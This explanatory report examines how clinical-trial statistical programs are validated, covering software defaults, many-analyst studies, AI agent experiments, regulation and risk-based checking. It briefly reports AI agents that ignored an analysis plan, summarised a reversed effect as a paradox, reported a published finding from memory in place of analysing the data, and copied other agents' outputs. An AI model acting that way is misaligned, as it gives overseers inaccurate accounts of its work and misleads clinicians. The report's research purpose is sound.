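Analysis of variance tests whether average results differ between groups, such as patients on four different drugs. It divides the variation in the data into "sums of squares", one for each factor, such as drug or disease. When every combination of drug and disease has the same number of patients, there is only one way to divide the variation. In unbalanced data, where these numbers differ, part of the variation could be attributed to either factor, and the result depends on the type of sum of squares used.

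Type I takes the factors in the order in which the programmer lists them, so the drug effect takes no account of disease if drug comes first. Type II adjusts the drug effect for disease. Type III also adjusts it for the interaction, meaning the extent to which the drug effect differs between diseases. CAMIS's *Getting Started* page applies all three to one set of 58 observations with four drugs and three diseases:

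| Type | Sum of squares for drug | F statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3,133 | 9.46 | 0.000056 |
| II | 3,063 | 9.25 | 0.000068 |
| III | 2,997 | 9.05 | 0.000081 |

The conclusion is the same in all three rows, but none of the values match. R's standard anova function and, by default, Python's statsmodels give Type I tests. In SAS, PROC GLM prints both Type I and Type III tests, and PROC MIXED gives Type III. If the specification asks only for "the p-value for drug", a SAS programmer may well take the Type III value while an R programmer takes the Type I value.

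Programmers need an extra package such as car or rstatix to get Type III results in R. Fox (2005), in *type III sums of squares in R*, explained on R's mailing list that his car package calculates these tests differently from SAS and needs the groups coded with a scheme such as contr.sum, which is not R's default. If the programmer forgets to change the coding, the program still runs and prints a plausible but wrong Type III table. R has no equivalent of SAS's Type IV.

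CAMIS's *R vs SAS Linear Models* compares R and SAS on a drug trial with 30 patients. When both programs use Type I sums of squares, those sums, the F statistics and the p-values are all the same.

### Penalised logistic regression in scikit-learn

The differences so far are mostly in the intervals and tests, but with logistic regression in Python, the estimate itself can change by half. Logistic regression estimates how a treatment affects the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient responds. R's glm function and SAS's PROC LOGISTIC find the coefficients that fit the data best. By default, the LogisticRegression function in scikit-learn, a Python machine learning package, also penalises large coefficients, which pulls them towards zero. The penalty often improves predictions for new cases but biases the estimate of a treatment effect.

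Suppose 15 of 20 patients respond to a drug and 5 of 20 respond to a placebo. The odds are 3 to 1 on the drug and 1 to 3 on placebo, so the odds ratio is 9 and its logarithm is 2.20. With scikit-learn's default penalty, the logarithm w has to satisfy:

> w = 2 × ln((15 − w) ÷ (5 + w))

The penalised coefficient is 1.47, which corresponds to an odds ratio of only 4.4. With ten times as many patients and the same response rates, the odds ratio would be 8.1, because the penalty matters less as the data grow. The penalised result also depends on the units, so recording age in months instead of years changes the coefficients in a way that it would not in ordinary logistic regression. Setting C, which controls the penalty, to infinity turns the penalty off. Programmers can also use statsmodels, whose standard logistic regression has no penalty.

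If responders are coded as 1 and the others as 0, PROC LOGISTIC in SAS models the probability of 0 by default. Unless the program names the event, the odds ratio for the same 40 patients is then 0.11 instead of 9.

Naming R or Python does not identify the calculation, because either language can have several packages for the same method. *Comparing programming languages for data analytics*, a peer-reviewed comparison of the two, warns that the same method can lead to "entirely different solutions" in different packages. This is less likely in SAS because the company supplies the standard procedures.

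### Random numbers and survey data

Some analyses cannot match exactly even with the same options. *clustra* (2025), a method from health-records research, groups patients by how a measurement changes over time. Its developers wrote it for R and SAS, which use the same random-number algorithm. When they gave both programs the same seed (the number that fixes the random sequence), R's first value was 0.369 and SAS's was 0.274. They think the two programs use the seed differently, and they aimed for equivalent results instead of identical ones.

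Trials face the same problem when the analysis fills in missing values with random draws, because a cell-by-cell comparison shows discrepancies throughout. The team has to either decide how much random variation to accept or have both programs read the same stored list of random numbers.

Some survey respondents can represent much more of the population than others, and the standard errors must reflect that. *Modelling Complex Survey Data Using R, SAS, SPSS and Stata* (2020) compared the four packages on data from the CLSA, a long-running Canadian study of ageing. It concluded that R gives accurate and reliable estimates and standard errors, and it included code for each package so analysts could check their own. Correct software can therefore handle a complicated method consistently, provided the analyst describes the survey's design properly in each package.

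### Using a second language for validation

A second language helps mainly by exposing choices the programmers didn't know they were making. If both programmers use SAS, both programs apply Breslow's method and give 0.584, and the comparison passes. Jen and colleagues write that, until recently, validation programs were nearly always in the same language as the production program. To their knowledge, nobody in clinical trial reporting had asked how to round halves until R and SAS rounded them differently.

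Most of these discoveries do not change a trial's conclusions, but they take time to investigate. In the white paper's heart-attack example, R and SAS gave the same twelve survival estimates but different confidence intervals for nine of them. The hazard ratio and its interval also differed. Two default settings explain all these differences. A team that knows about the settings can fix the comparison in a few minutes, but otherwise it may search both programs for a mistake that isn't there.

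Harmless discrepancies can also weaken the check. Programmers who see many of them may start to dismiss them or widen the tolerance until they disappear, which could hide real errors. Or they may try different options in the validation program until its numbers match, without asking which option the statistician intended.

It is better to write choices such as the method for ties, the type of interval, the degrees of freedom and the rounding rule into the statistical analysis plan or the specification. Jen and colleagues recommend considering software differences while planning the study and recording the packages and versions used. But some choices have no equivalent in the other language. CAMIS's *Multivariate Analysis of Variance in R vs SAS* describes a comparison of one group with the others that is easy to run in SAS but nobody has yet reproduced in R.

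The FDA does not require any particular software, so companies can use R for the production program, the validation program or both. The R Consortium has tested this with a series of pilot submissions. Its members sent the first in November 2021, and FDA staff could reproduce the numerical results. For the third, sent in August 2023, the R Consortium rebuilt the Alzheimer's trial's analysis datasets. The FDA accepted it a year later, according to *Shiny for Submission* (Parmar, 2026). The fourth packaged an interactive application so that reviewers could run it more easily, and the FDA sent its review letter in May 2026.

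These pilots show that the FDA can receive and run analyses written in R, but not that R and SAS would give the same numbers for a new trial. R Consortium's *Making R Submissions Reviewable for FDA* reports that, in a June 2026 discussion, working-group members said reviewers had sometimes struggled to recreate a company's R setup or validate its results. A reviewer who repeats an R analysis in SAS will also see the differences in defaults, which the company needs to be able to explain.

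Using a second language does not correct a misreading that both programmers share, and in the experiments with AI programmers it reduced shared failures only slightly. In the heart-attack data, survival time starts at admission to hospital. If an analysis plan meant it to start at discharge and both programmers used admission, they would get the same wrong hazard ratio, and their agreement would look especially convincing because they had used different software packages.

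Differences between software packages still matter when AI agents do the analysis, because an agent may use a package's defaults without mentioning them. *Fisher-R1* (2026), a system that trains agents to test hypotheses, uses R partly because Python's statistical packages often have different defaults. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a system that runs each analysis in Python and then in R, after checking that both have loaded the same data file. Fourteen rules settle details that the analysis plan leaves open. One calls for Welch's test, which allows the groups to have different variances, when the plan does not mention variances. R's t-test function uses Welch's test by default, but the one in Python's SciPy package assumes equal variances.

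If the plan does not say which kind of test to use, the system runs both a standard test and a rank-based one, so the results show that the choice was left open. This handles an ambiguous plan better than two separate programs that happen to make the same guess. However, if one of the fourteen rules does not suit a trial, both results will be wrong.

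## Studies in which several teams or agents work from one description

A fault in the specification or the data can affect both programs, no matter how strictly a team separates its programmers. There are four kinds of such faults, and comparing the outputs can reveal only one of them.

| Fault | Example | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is wrong | The rule for the first treatment date omits the placebo clause | match |
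| The specification is silent, and each programmer fills the gap | It has no rule for adverse events that begin on the day of the first dose | discrepancy, but only if the programmers choose different rules and some patient had such an event |
| The specification is ambiguous, and both programmers choose the same wrong reading | "Events per month" should mean all events divided by all months, but both average the patients' rates | match |
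| Both programmers trust the same faulty data | The dataset repeats a patient's score from the previous visit | match |

Comparing the programmers' results exposes an ambiguous line if they read it differently, but it can miss gaps and ambiguities that most people would resolve the same way. Several studies have measured how common these are by giving many teams, or many AI agents, the same description.

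### Nine teams and one patient cohort

In *Reproducible variability* (Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues, 2023), nine teams rebuilt the patient group, or cohort, of a published study from its text. The study had tested whether a class of diabetes drugs, the GLP-1 receptor agonists, reduces flare-ups of chronic lung disease. The organisers chose it partly for its full description of the design, which included a flow chart, a timeline and lists of diagnosis codes. The 54 participants had one working day. All the teams used the same software and code lists, so they could differ only in the logic they used to define the cohort.

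The organisers and the study's original author had already built a master cohort of 6,196 patients. The nine teams' cohorts ranged from 2,159 to 63,619 patients. Every team departed from the master on at least four of the ten eligibility criteria, and all nine teams matched it on only two of the same criteria, a minimum age and a year of earlier records.

The overlap between two cohorts is the number of patients in both divided by the number in either. For example, two cohorts of 6,000 with 1,000 patients in common overlap by 9%. The median overlap between two teams' cohorts was 10%. For overlap with the master cohort, the paper reports a median of 9.4% and an interquartile range of 15.3% to 16.2%, which cannot both be right because the median must fall within that range. If any two of these teams had been the production and validation programmers of a trial, comparing their cohorts would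 have exposed the unclear text immediately.

One criterion shows why the cohorts differed so much. Patients needed at least one inpatient or two outpatient visits with diabetes and lung disease, based on diagnoses or dispensed medicines, in the year before they started the drug. The teams turned this criterion into four different rules. Only one rule required both diseases at the same visit. Some rules counted the day the patient started the drug, and others stopped the day before.

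However, all four rules differed from the master in the same two ways. They accepted a medicine in place of a lung disease diagnosis, whereas the master counted the medicine only alongside a diagnosis. They also applied the requirement for one or two visits to diabetes, for which the master needed just one diagnosis. Comparing the teams' programs with each other would not have revealed either difference. The shared reading may have mattered a great deal, because the lung disease rule excluded more patients than any other. Only 44,668 of the 570,664 people who had started the drug satisfied the master's version.

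A small error in Ostropolets and colleagues' paper is an example of a wrong specification. Their summary of the cohort reverses the visit rule, giving it as one outpatient or two inpatient visits instead of one inpatient or two outpatient visits. Two careful programmers working from that summary would produce the same wrong cohort.

The master is also an imperfect standard, since the original study had 4,150 patients on the drug, about a third fewer than the master. Ostropolets and colleagues attribute some of the differences in patient characteristics to different extracts of the database. A later rebuild, *Glucagon‐Like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists and Chronic Lower Respiratory Disease*, came much closer to the original count, with 4,315 patients. The experiment also covers only one study, and a journal's methods section is much less detailed than a trial specification, so trial programmers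 would probably diverge less often than these teams did.

### One hundred and fifty rebuilt studies

For the REPEAT project, Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues (2022, *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data*) rebuilt 150 published studies of medical treatments from the same American and British databases the original researchers had used. Their teams worked from the papers without looking at the results, and made an assumption wherever the text left something out. They also checked how clearly 250 papers described their methods, and found that only three required no assumptions.

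The rebuilt effect sizes correlated with the originals at 0.85. The ratio of original to rebuilt effect size was typically 1.0 and ranged from 0.3 to 2.1. In 18% of the studies that compared treatments, the two estimates pointed in opposite directions.

Cohort sizes agreed less well. In 21% of the studies, the rebuilt cohort was less than half or more than twice the size of the original, yet the effect sizes in these studies were about as close to the originals as in the rest. Two programs that produce the same hazard ratio may therefore have selected quite different patients. A trial team that compares only the final tables could miss this, which is a good reason to compare the analysis datasets as well.

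Some missing details were too specific to guess. A breast cancer study reported that 97% of its patients scored zero on a modified index of other illnesses, but did not describe the modification. With the standard index, which counts cancer itself, only 12% of the rebuilt cohort scored zero. Leaving out the cancer item raised this only to 74%. Another study described counting only the main diagnosis at discharge, but a paper it cited counted any diagnosis. The original hazard ratio was 0.6 times the rebuilt one under the first rule and 1.4 times under the second, so neither rule reproduced it.

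REPEAT also has examples of faults that comparing outputs can miss. Where a paper clearly described a flawed method, Wang and colleagues reproduced the result along with the flaw. In a study of benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives), the reproduced death rate was 13 to 16 per 100 person-years higher than the original, largely because the data supplier had since revised its records for earlier years. The difference appeared only because the two teams used different releases of the data. Two programmers using the same release would have agreed, even if it was the less accurate one.

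### How much detail the teams receive

Agreement improves when teams receive more detail. In *The reliability of replications*, 85 teams tried to reproduce the results of one study of immigration and policy preferences. Some received the original code and others only a description of the methods and results. Their reproductions had the same sign and fell on the same side of the significance threshold 95.7% of the time with the code and 89.3% without it. They matched to the second decimal place 76.9% of the time with the code and 48.1% without it. As with any rerun, mistakes in the original code would have carried over. Nearly a quarter of the reproductions with code still missed the second decimal, for reasons that included mistakes and differences in procedure.

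"Many-analysts" studies give teams only data and a hypothesis. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 71 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 16.9% were significantly positive, and most of the rest showed no significant effect. Of the teams' 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 were that the data could not test it. Neither the researchers' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the differences.

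Such a study has no single correct answer, so its results do not give an error rate. They show how many choices a statistical analysis plan must settle before comparing two programs can serve as a check.

### Twenty-seven runs of one agent

Repeated runs of one AI model often agreed, whereas people working from an incomplete description mostly disagreed. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on data from a published study of 7,802 eyes with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The study's data and R code are public, so the researchers had reference results. They used three versions of the tool: Chat, which works through conversation; Code, which runs programs on the user's computer; and Cowork, which has the most freedom to choose its own methods.

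Each version attempted each of the three tasks three times in separate sessions, for a total of 27 runs. In the first task, the agent received only the data and proposed research questions. In the second, it received definitions of three outcomes, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the third, it received a detailed plan based on the original paper. The table shows the results for the main outcome, the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The hazard ratio measures how much faster or slower eyes reached this level for each additional five letters they could read at the start.

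| Run | Eyes, from outcome definitions | Eyes, from the detailed plan | Hazard ratio, from the detailed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5,978 | 5,978 | 1.434 |
| Chat 1 | 5,794 | 5,978 | 1.260 |
| Chat 2 | 5,794 | 5,978 | 1.219 |
| Chat 3 | 5,794 | 5,978 | about 1.430 |
| Code 1 | 5,794 | 5,978 | 1.264 |
| Code 2 | 5,794 | 5,978 | 1.436 |
| Code 3 | 5,794 | 5,978 | about 1.430 |
| Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 5,978 | 1.433 |
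| Cowork 2 | 5,978 | 5,809 | 1.261 |
| Cowork 3 | 5,794 | run failed | run failed |

When given only the outcome definitions, all six Chat and Code runs wrongly excluded the same 184 eyes. Wu and colleagues traced this to a strict inequality, as in "more than" where the rule should be "at least". The definitions had not stated how to treat eyes exactly on the boundary, and the agent excluded them almost every time. Seven of the nine runs produced the same wrong cohort of 5,794 eyes. If a team had used one of those seven for production and picked another of the nine at random for validation, the wrong cohort would have passed the comparison 75% of the time.

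The main results would not have revealed the mistake either. The estimated median time to 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run. Most of the runs with the missing eyes also had a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter, or about 1.436 per five letters, which is nearly the same as the reference. Leaving out 184 eyes made little difference here, but the same kind of mistake could matter in a small trial.

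The detailed plan stated the boundary, and seven of the eight completed runs then had the right cohort. Four runs had a different error, with hazard ratios between 1.219 and 1.264 instead of about 1.43. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the number of injections, which the agent had included in the model even though the plan said to leave it out and explained why.

This error is easier to catch because only half the runs had it. A tolerance of 0.01 would accept any two of the four good hazard ratios, but also any two of the three bad ones near 1.26. If one of the four bad runs were the production program and another completed run were the check, the two hazard ratios would differ by more than the tolerance 79% of the time. If the team also compared the number of eyes, it would find a discrepancy 93% of the time. The detailed plan thus replaced an error that most runs shared with one that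 a second program would usually catch, although these percentages come from very few runs of a single model.

The paper's text and its results table disagree in places. According to the text, every completed run with the detailed plan had 5,978 eyes, but the table gives 5,809 for the second Cowork run. The text counts six runs with 5,794 eyes, while the table has seven. According to the text, every run that split the follow-up into intervals, as the plan required, included the injection count. But the table lists several such runs with hazard ratios near 1.43, and one is marked as having an unaffected ratio. A footnote describes the injection count as a required variable. The hazard ratios are therefore a better guide than the text to how many runs went wrong.

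A good plan did not always lead to a good program. Of the plans the agent wrote itself, the most detailed excluded the injection count, but the program included it and gave a hazard ratio of 1.329. The least specific plan led to the right cohort. In one run with the detailed plan, the agent switched from R to Python and cut the follow-up into 83,088 intervals instead of 35,949. That program reversed the estimated effect of baseline vision on another outcome, and the agent described the reversal as a paradox in its summary. Eight of the 17 summaries were satisfactory on every criterion, and two contained errors that could mislead a doctor.

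Memory of the published paper does not seem to explain the results. Asked without any files, the model recalled the cohort of 5,978 and the hazard ratio of 1.43, but its programs often gave other values. The original analysis also had flaws. It ignored that two eyes can belong to one patient, and some variables violated an assumption of the statistical model. The agents repeated the analysis without checking, and two programs built from that plan would have matched while sharing its errors. When the researchers later told the agents to run diagnostic tests, 17 of 18 runs did so.

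### Many agents on one dataset

Larger experiments show which choices agents of the same model tend to share. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6, test six hypotheses about trading in an American share fund from 2015 to 2024. The middle half of their estimates of annual growth in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points. Whether agents measured volume in dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most 0.25 points.

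The agents' choice of measure for market efficiency depended on the model. Eighty-seven percent of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation (whether one price change predicts the next), and every Opus agent used variance ratios, which compare price swings over short and long periods. Two Sonnet agents would therefore both use autocorrelation about 76% of the time, and two Opus agents would always agree. A Sonnet agent and an Opus agent would agree at most 13% of the time. A trial team using one agent of each model would usually find that its plan had left the measure open, but would usually miss this with two agents of the same model.

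The agents also needed isolated workspaces, because in early runs without them, agents found and copied other agents' outputs. In the main experiment, written reviews by other agents hardly changed the spread of results, but showing the agents the five top-rated reports narrowed it sharply. Gao and Xiao attribute the narrowing mostly to imitation.

The prompt is also part of the specification, so if a trial team gives two agents the same leading prompt, both could lean the same way. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran four models 4,946 times across three datasets. They fixed in advance which quantity to estimate, and an AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, but the accepted runs still reached opposite conclusions. The researchers also varied the prompt, from scepticism about the hypothesis to open encouragement to find support for it. The share of runs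 that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, depending on the dataset.

In pilot runs, some agents reported a published finding from memory instead of analysing the data. Two agents that recalled the same finding would agree even though neither had analysed the data.

Agents' estimates differed less when they worked from a documented method. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's written specification for studying whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, and let them depart from it where they saw reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around the human team's, and the choices the specification left open did not change the conclusion. This was one specification for a much-studied dataset, so the result may not hold for a new trial.

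### Flagging gaps before anyone writes code

The obvious remedy is to find the gaps in a specification before programming starts. Sometimes one question is enough to fill a gap. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* describes a trial in which 115 of 203 patients had no outcome data and the trial's paper did not explain how the analysis had handled them. When the researchers asked, the trial's authors replied that they had analysed only the other 88. Answers are harder to get years later than during a trial, when a programmer can ask a statistician who is still working on the project. About half of the authors whom Wang and colleagues contacted replied, and only 26 of the 150 clarified matters fully or accepted the assumptions.

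AI agents can draw up the list of questions. In the method that Gao and Xiao developed after their experiment, one agent lists the choices that a published analysis left open. A second agent rates each option as valid or invalid before anyone has computed an estimate, so the results cannot influence the rating. A third runs the valid options, and a fourth reviews the code. On ten published papers, the method reproduced every original estimate, and in five of them the paper's own data did not support a claim that the result was robust. The method cost tens of dollars per paper. In a trial, the statistician could settle the listed choices and add the answers to the specification. The ratings still depend on an AI model's judgement, and that model may miss the same problems as the programmers' models.

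No list of analysis choices made in advance will be complete. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) note in *ForkSCOPE* that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from the runs of Bertran and colleagues fell outside the fixed list of categories. Their system extracts each choice from the finished code, marks as "silent" those that the written report does not mention, and asks a person about cases it cannot resolve. This suits double programming because it can reveal a choice that both programs made identically, which comparing their outputs never does.

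The wording of the answers also matters. One plan in the macular degeneration study stated that the injection count "may be used", and the program left it out. Wu and colleagues recommend firm instructions and explicit boundaries. Merck's pilot of AI programming also revealed ambiguities in its specifications.

When teams settle every choice together, their programs agree even where a choice is wrong. In *Real‐world reproducibility study characterizing patients newly diagnosed with multiple myeloma*, two teams using different software got nearly identical results for patients with this blood cancer. The paper attributes this to the detailed design and operational decisions the teams shared. The matching results show that both tools carried out those decisions properly, but not that the decisions were right. Several of the paper's authors worked for the company whose software one team used.

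### Giving the second programmer the protocol

The validation programmer can catch a wrong specification by working from the trial's protocol (the document that sets out how the trial will run) and the statistical analysis plan, without seeing the specification. If the specification omits the placebo clause but the plan defines the first treatment date correctly, the two programs will disagree.

In the invented trial with 100 variables, one wrong line in the specification raised the share of production errors that coincided with a validation error to 24%, even with two very different methods. The share falls to about 1.6% if the validation programmer works from a correct plan and finds the affected variable as easy as any other.

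None of these studies tested the arrangement directly, but the runs in the macular degeneration study allow a rough trial of it. A run given the detailed plan can serve as the production program, and a run given only the outcome definitions can serve as the check. All four production programs with a wrong hazard ratio would disagree with every check that produced a hazard ratio, whereas a check that also followed the detailed plan would expose them 79% of the time. The arrangement would also raise many false alarms. For a production program with the right cohort, seven of the nine checks would wrongly report a different number of eyes.

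Those checks were based on much less information than a protocol and an analysis plan would provide, so a real trial should produce fewer false alarms. The team could also reduce false alarms by using this arrangement only for the main outcomes and the datasets behind them. The arrangement does not help if the analysis plan itself is wrong, as with the overlooked pairs of eyes. Someone has to question the plan, and a programmer whose task is to match another program has little reason to do so.

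Faulty data need a similar remedy, which is to start the second program from an earlier stage of the data. In the public Alzheimer's trial, the R Consortium found wrong scores in the original analysis dataset by rebuilding it. A validation programmer who started from that dataset would have copied them all. If a clinic typed the wrong score into the trial's database, both programs will reproduce it, and only a check against the patient's medical notes can find the mistake.

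## Surveys, rules and validation records from clinical trials

Regulators in the United States, Europe, Britain and Japan expect drug companies to check their statistical programs, but none requires double programming. Companies and university trial units mostly use it anyway, at least for the most important results. Much less is known about how many errors it catches.

### What regulators require

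The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree on common rules, publishes the guideline on good clinical practice. Section 3.16.2 of the latest version, E6(R3), from January 2025, covers statistical programming. As Finnemeyer and Phares quote it, the sponsor should ensure "appropriate and documented quality control of statistical programming and data analysis" for sample-size calculations, results for the committee that monitors the trial, and outputs in the trial report. The sponsor should also keep records of the checks and be able to trace every output to the program that produced it. The section does not specify a method of checking, so double programming is one way to comply.

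E6(R3) also leaves more to the sponsor's judgement than E6(R2), which called for quality control at each stage of data handling. E6(R3) adds that sponsors should apply this control "using a risk-based approach", so a team may check a table more lightly if an error in it is unlikely or would do little harm.

For the validation of statistical analyses, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) refer to the ICH guidelines. The British regulator is more specific. Gamble and colleagues reprint a list from its 2012 guide, which accepts double programming, as well as detailed checks of the output against the raw data combined with a code review. The list also includes using previously validated code, checking the log that the software writes as it runs, checking newly derived variables, and reviewing spreadsheet formulas. Some of these techniques catch far fewer errors than others. For example,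 a program without the placebo clause runs normally, so its log would show nothing wrong.

### Rules on the use of AI

The FDA has been slow to settle its rules on AI. It issued *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) as a draft in January of that year, and the government's list of guidance documents still described it as a draft in late July 2026. The timetable is uncertain. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the agency has lost its chief AI officer and its commissioner, Marty Makary, who championed AI, though the acting commissioner says that AI remains a top priority.

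DiMe, a digital medicine society, summarises the draft as a seven-step assessment of whether an AI model is credible for a particular use. The model's risk depends on how much it contributes compared with other evidence (its influence) and on the consequences of a wrong decision. An agent that writes the production program for a trial's main result would score high on consequences. If a person writes the validation program, the agent's influence should be lower, because the result no longer depends on the agent alone. A validation program from the same model should lower it much less, because two versions from one model often fail together.

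European regulators have added only general principles. The EMA and the FDA jointly released ten in January 2026, according to an FDA notice (2026). The headings in EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* include a risk-based approach, a clear context of use and good documentation of data. Companies "can consider" the principles, and none of the headings concerns checking statistical programs.

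The FDA has been firmer about AI in drug manufacturing. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) describes an April 2026 warning letter in which the FDA told a manufacturer that an authorised person must review and clear any output from an AI agent. It is unclear how thorough that review must be. The letter does not cover trial statistics, but if the FDA took the same view there, two matching programs from AI agents would not be enough without a person's approval.

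### What trial units and companies do

Gamble and colleagues surveyed Britain's 48 registered trial units in October 2017, and 31 answered. Of these, 97% routinely validated the programs for final analyses, but only 57% did so for interim analyses, which are run during the trial. When describing their validation methods, 24 of the 31 units (77%) mentioned double programming, 10 mentioned code review, and two had another statistician rerun the code. Some units used more than one method.

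Most of the 24 units applied double programming mainly to the primary outcome, the result the trial is designed to test. Only three had considered the method or its extent in a formal risk assessment. The survey is nine years old, a third of the units did not answer, and academic units have smaller budgets than drug companies, so the figures are a poor guide to industry practice today.

The most recent evidence on company practice comes from an internal survey by the working group behind Finnemeyer and Phares' 2026 paper. The group is part of PHUSE, the association that co-founded CAMIS. Programmers at drug companies, biotechnology firms and contract research firms said they consistently use "full quality control", which here seems to mean double programming, for all datasets in the industry formats. For tables, figures and listings, practice ranged from a simple review to three separate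 programs. The paper does not report how many people answered or how the group chose them.

The group also ran a public survey through LinkedIn and received 48 responses. In the preliminary results, 25% of respondents wanted more investment in tools and 20% complained of mismatched processes and systems, or about 12 and 10 people if the percentages refer to all 48 responses. The paper does not report how many of these respondents use double programming.

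Finnemeyer and Phares give several reasons why companies keep double programming. Programmers consider it better than code review. Analysis programs are usually specific to one trial and change as data arrive, so companies have not thought it worthwhile to test them as thoroughly as general-purpose software. Double programming also produces evidence that an inspector can easily understand, because a clean comparison report shows that a second person obtained the same numbers, and this would be a reason to keep it even if it caught few errors.

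The same paper raises three objections to double programming: the cost of a second programmer, validation programmers who work towards the production numbers, and misunderstandings that both programmers share. Only the cost is a direct reason to do less of it. The other two could equally justify separating the programmers more strictly or having the validation programmer work from the protocol.

### Ranking programs by risk

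Both papers recommend that teams vary how they check programs according to the risk. Gamble and colleagues sorted trial programs into six categories and rated each for the likelihood and impact of an error. They discussed the approach at two workshops in 2018, with 15 and 47 participants, and a British inspector commented on the result.

| Type of program | Impact of an error | Likelihood | Recommended check |
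|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning patients to treatments at random | Catastrophic | Unlikely | Validate the list and the system that delivers it, in proportion to their complexity |
| Exploring the data | Minor | Unlikely | None |
| Complex checks for data errors | Moderate | Possible | Test on data modified to contain errors; no second program |
| Analysis datasets | Major | Possible | Double programming for complex derivations and for who counts in the analysis; code review and checks against raw data for simple ones |
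| Monitoring reports during the trial | Major | Possible | Double programming for safety, the primary outcome and other key variables; none for recruitment figures |
| Interim and final analyses | Major or catastrophic | Possible | Double programming for the primary outcome, safety and complex secondary outcomes; double programming or a code check for the rest |

Finnemeyer and Phares instead rate individual datasets and tables by the likelihood and severity of an error. Likelihood depends on how complex the source data, output and programming logic are, and severity depends on what the output is for or what other people will build from it.

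| Rating | Likelihood of an error | Severity of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Adverse event dataset and tables; safety listings | Medical history data; tables with little role in regulatory decisions |
| Medium | Vital signs and heart-tracing datasets; summaries of mixed models | The same datasets; safety tables |
| High | ADSL; time-to-event dataset; efficacy figures | ADSL; efficacy tables |

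They reserve double programming for outputs that rate high on both scales and recommend lighter checks as the ratings fall. ADSL, which contains the first treatment date, would still get a second program.

The two schemes differ on safety results. Gamble and colleagues would have a second programmer reproduce the key ones, while the second scheme would give an adverse event table a lighter check because it is low on likelihood and medium on severity. The low likelihood rating is questionable. When the R Consortium rebuilt the public Alzheimer's data, one of the substantial discrepancies was in the durations of four adverse events with incomplete start dates. The medium rating for mixed models is also questionable, since the choice of degrees of freedom or software package can change their results.

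Neither scheme scores how easily someone would notice an error without a second program. Gamble and colleagues list this among the steps of a risk assessment, but their table has no rating for it. Double programming adds most where a wrong value looks plausible, so a team could give a lighter check to an important output if its errors would be obvious.

Both sets of ratings come from the judgement of experienced people. Neither paper compares them with records of where errors actually occurred.

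### Errors found and hours spent

*Assessing Performance of Risk-based Testing* (Randall and Coar, 2020) describes a seven-step method that a company could use to collect validation records. The team maps its programming process, lists every dataset, table and listing, rates each as low, moderate or high risk, and assigns a check to match the risk. It then documents these decisions, carries out the checks and reviews the results. For each error, the team records who found it, at what stage and how, why earlier checks missed it, what caused it and what harm it did.

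The paper contains no data from the company's own projects. Its only graph of results, which shows quality rising steeply with effort and then levelling off, is an illustration based on professional experience. Finnemeyer and Phares cite the paper when they argue that extra effort may add little quality, so both papers rely on the same experience. Randall and Coar also state that mistakes happen even after full double programming, but do not say how often.

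None of these papers on trial practice reports how many errors double programming found, or compares those errors with the ones code review would have found. Ordinary record-keeping is unlikely to supply these counts, because E6(R3) calls for records of the checks a sponsor performed, and a company could meet that requirement with a file showing that every program eventually passed. For this reason, Randall and Coar urge teams to keep the details of every issue.

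Even detailed records could mislead. Staff may leave out errors if managers judge them by the counts, and the records can include only errors that someone detected. A team that assigns checks by risk also uses double programming for the hardest outputs and review for the easiest, so double programming might miss more errors even if it is the better check. A fair comparison would need both a separate review and a second program for the same outputs, which would also let the team use Pólya's formula.

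Records of what caused discrepancies could also show how much detail a specification needs. According to Randall and Coar, too little detail leads to discrepancies because programmers interpret the text differently. Too much can make them stop thinking, so the two programs become more alike and nobody asks whether the instruction makes sense. The SQL experiment by Xu and colleagues supported giving AI models more detail, but its detailed descriptions were correct, which a trial's specification may not be.

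The cost figures are estimates too:

| Claim | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Validation can often take longer than the original programming, especially with repeated corrections | Randall and Coar, 2017 | Experience at one contract research firm |
| Up to 80% of the tables in the SDTM format could be automated with minimal validation | Gupta and Sabat Stofsel | No data given; one author's company sells an alternative |
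| Beyond a certain point, extra effort adds little quality | Randall and Coar, 2020 | Experience and an illustrative curve |

If the first claim is right, double programming more than doubles programming time. None of these papers reports measured hours for a second program or for the review that would replace it, so how much time switching would save is unknown. Randall and Coar explain that hours per table are difficult to collect because programmers work on several things at once, and they suggest measuring the time to reach project milestones instead.

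### The dispute over using double programming less

People who want to limit double programming to high-risk outputs argue that teams waste much of the effort they put into it. Randall and Coar have seen teams spend hours or even days checking derived variables that never appeared in a report. Their 2017 paper gives examples of errors that may not be worth the effort of finding, such as a shortened text field, a table with a slightly wrong title, or a few unconverted laboratory values among tens of thousands. They add that the effect of such errors depends on the study.

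As a rough illustration, the production program in the invented trial gets an average of 3.45 of the 100 derived variables wrong, including 2.5 of the five hard ones. The table assumes that a code review finds half of the errors it could detect, including half of those that both programs share.

| Checks | Validation programs needed | Wrong variables caught, out of 3.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Double programming for all 100 variables | 100 | 2.4 |
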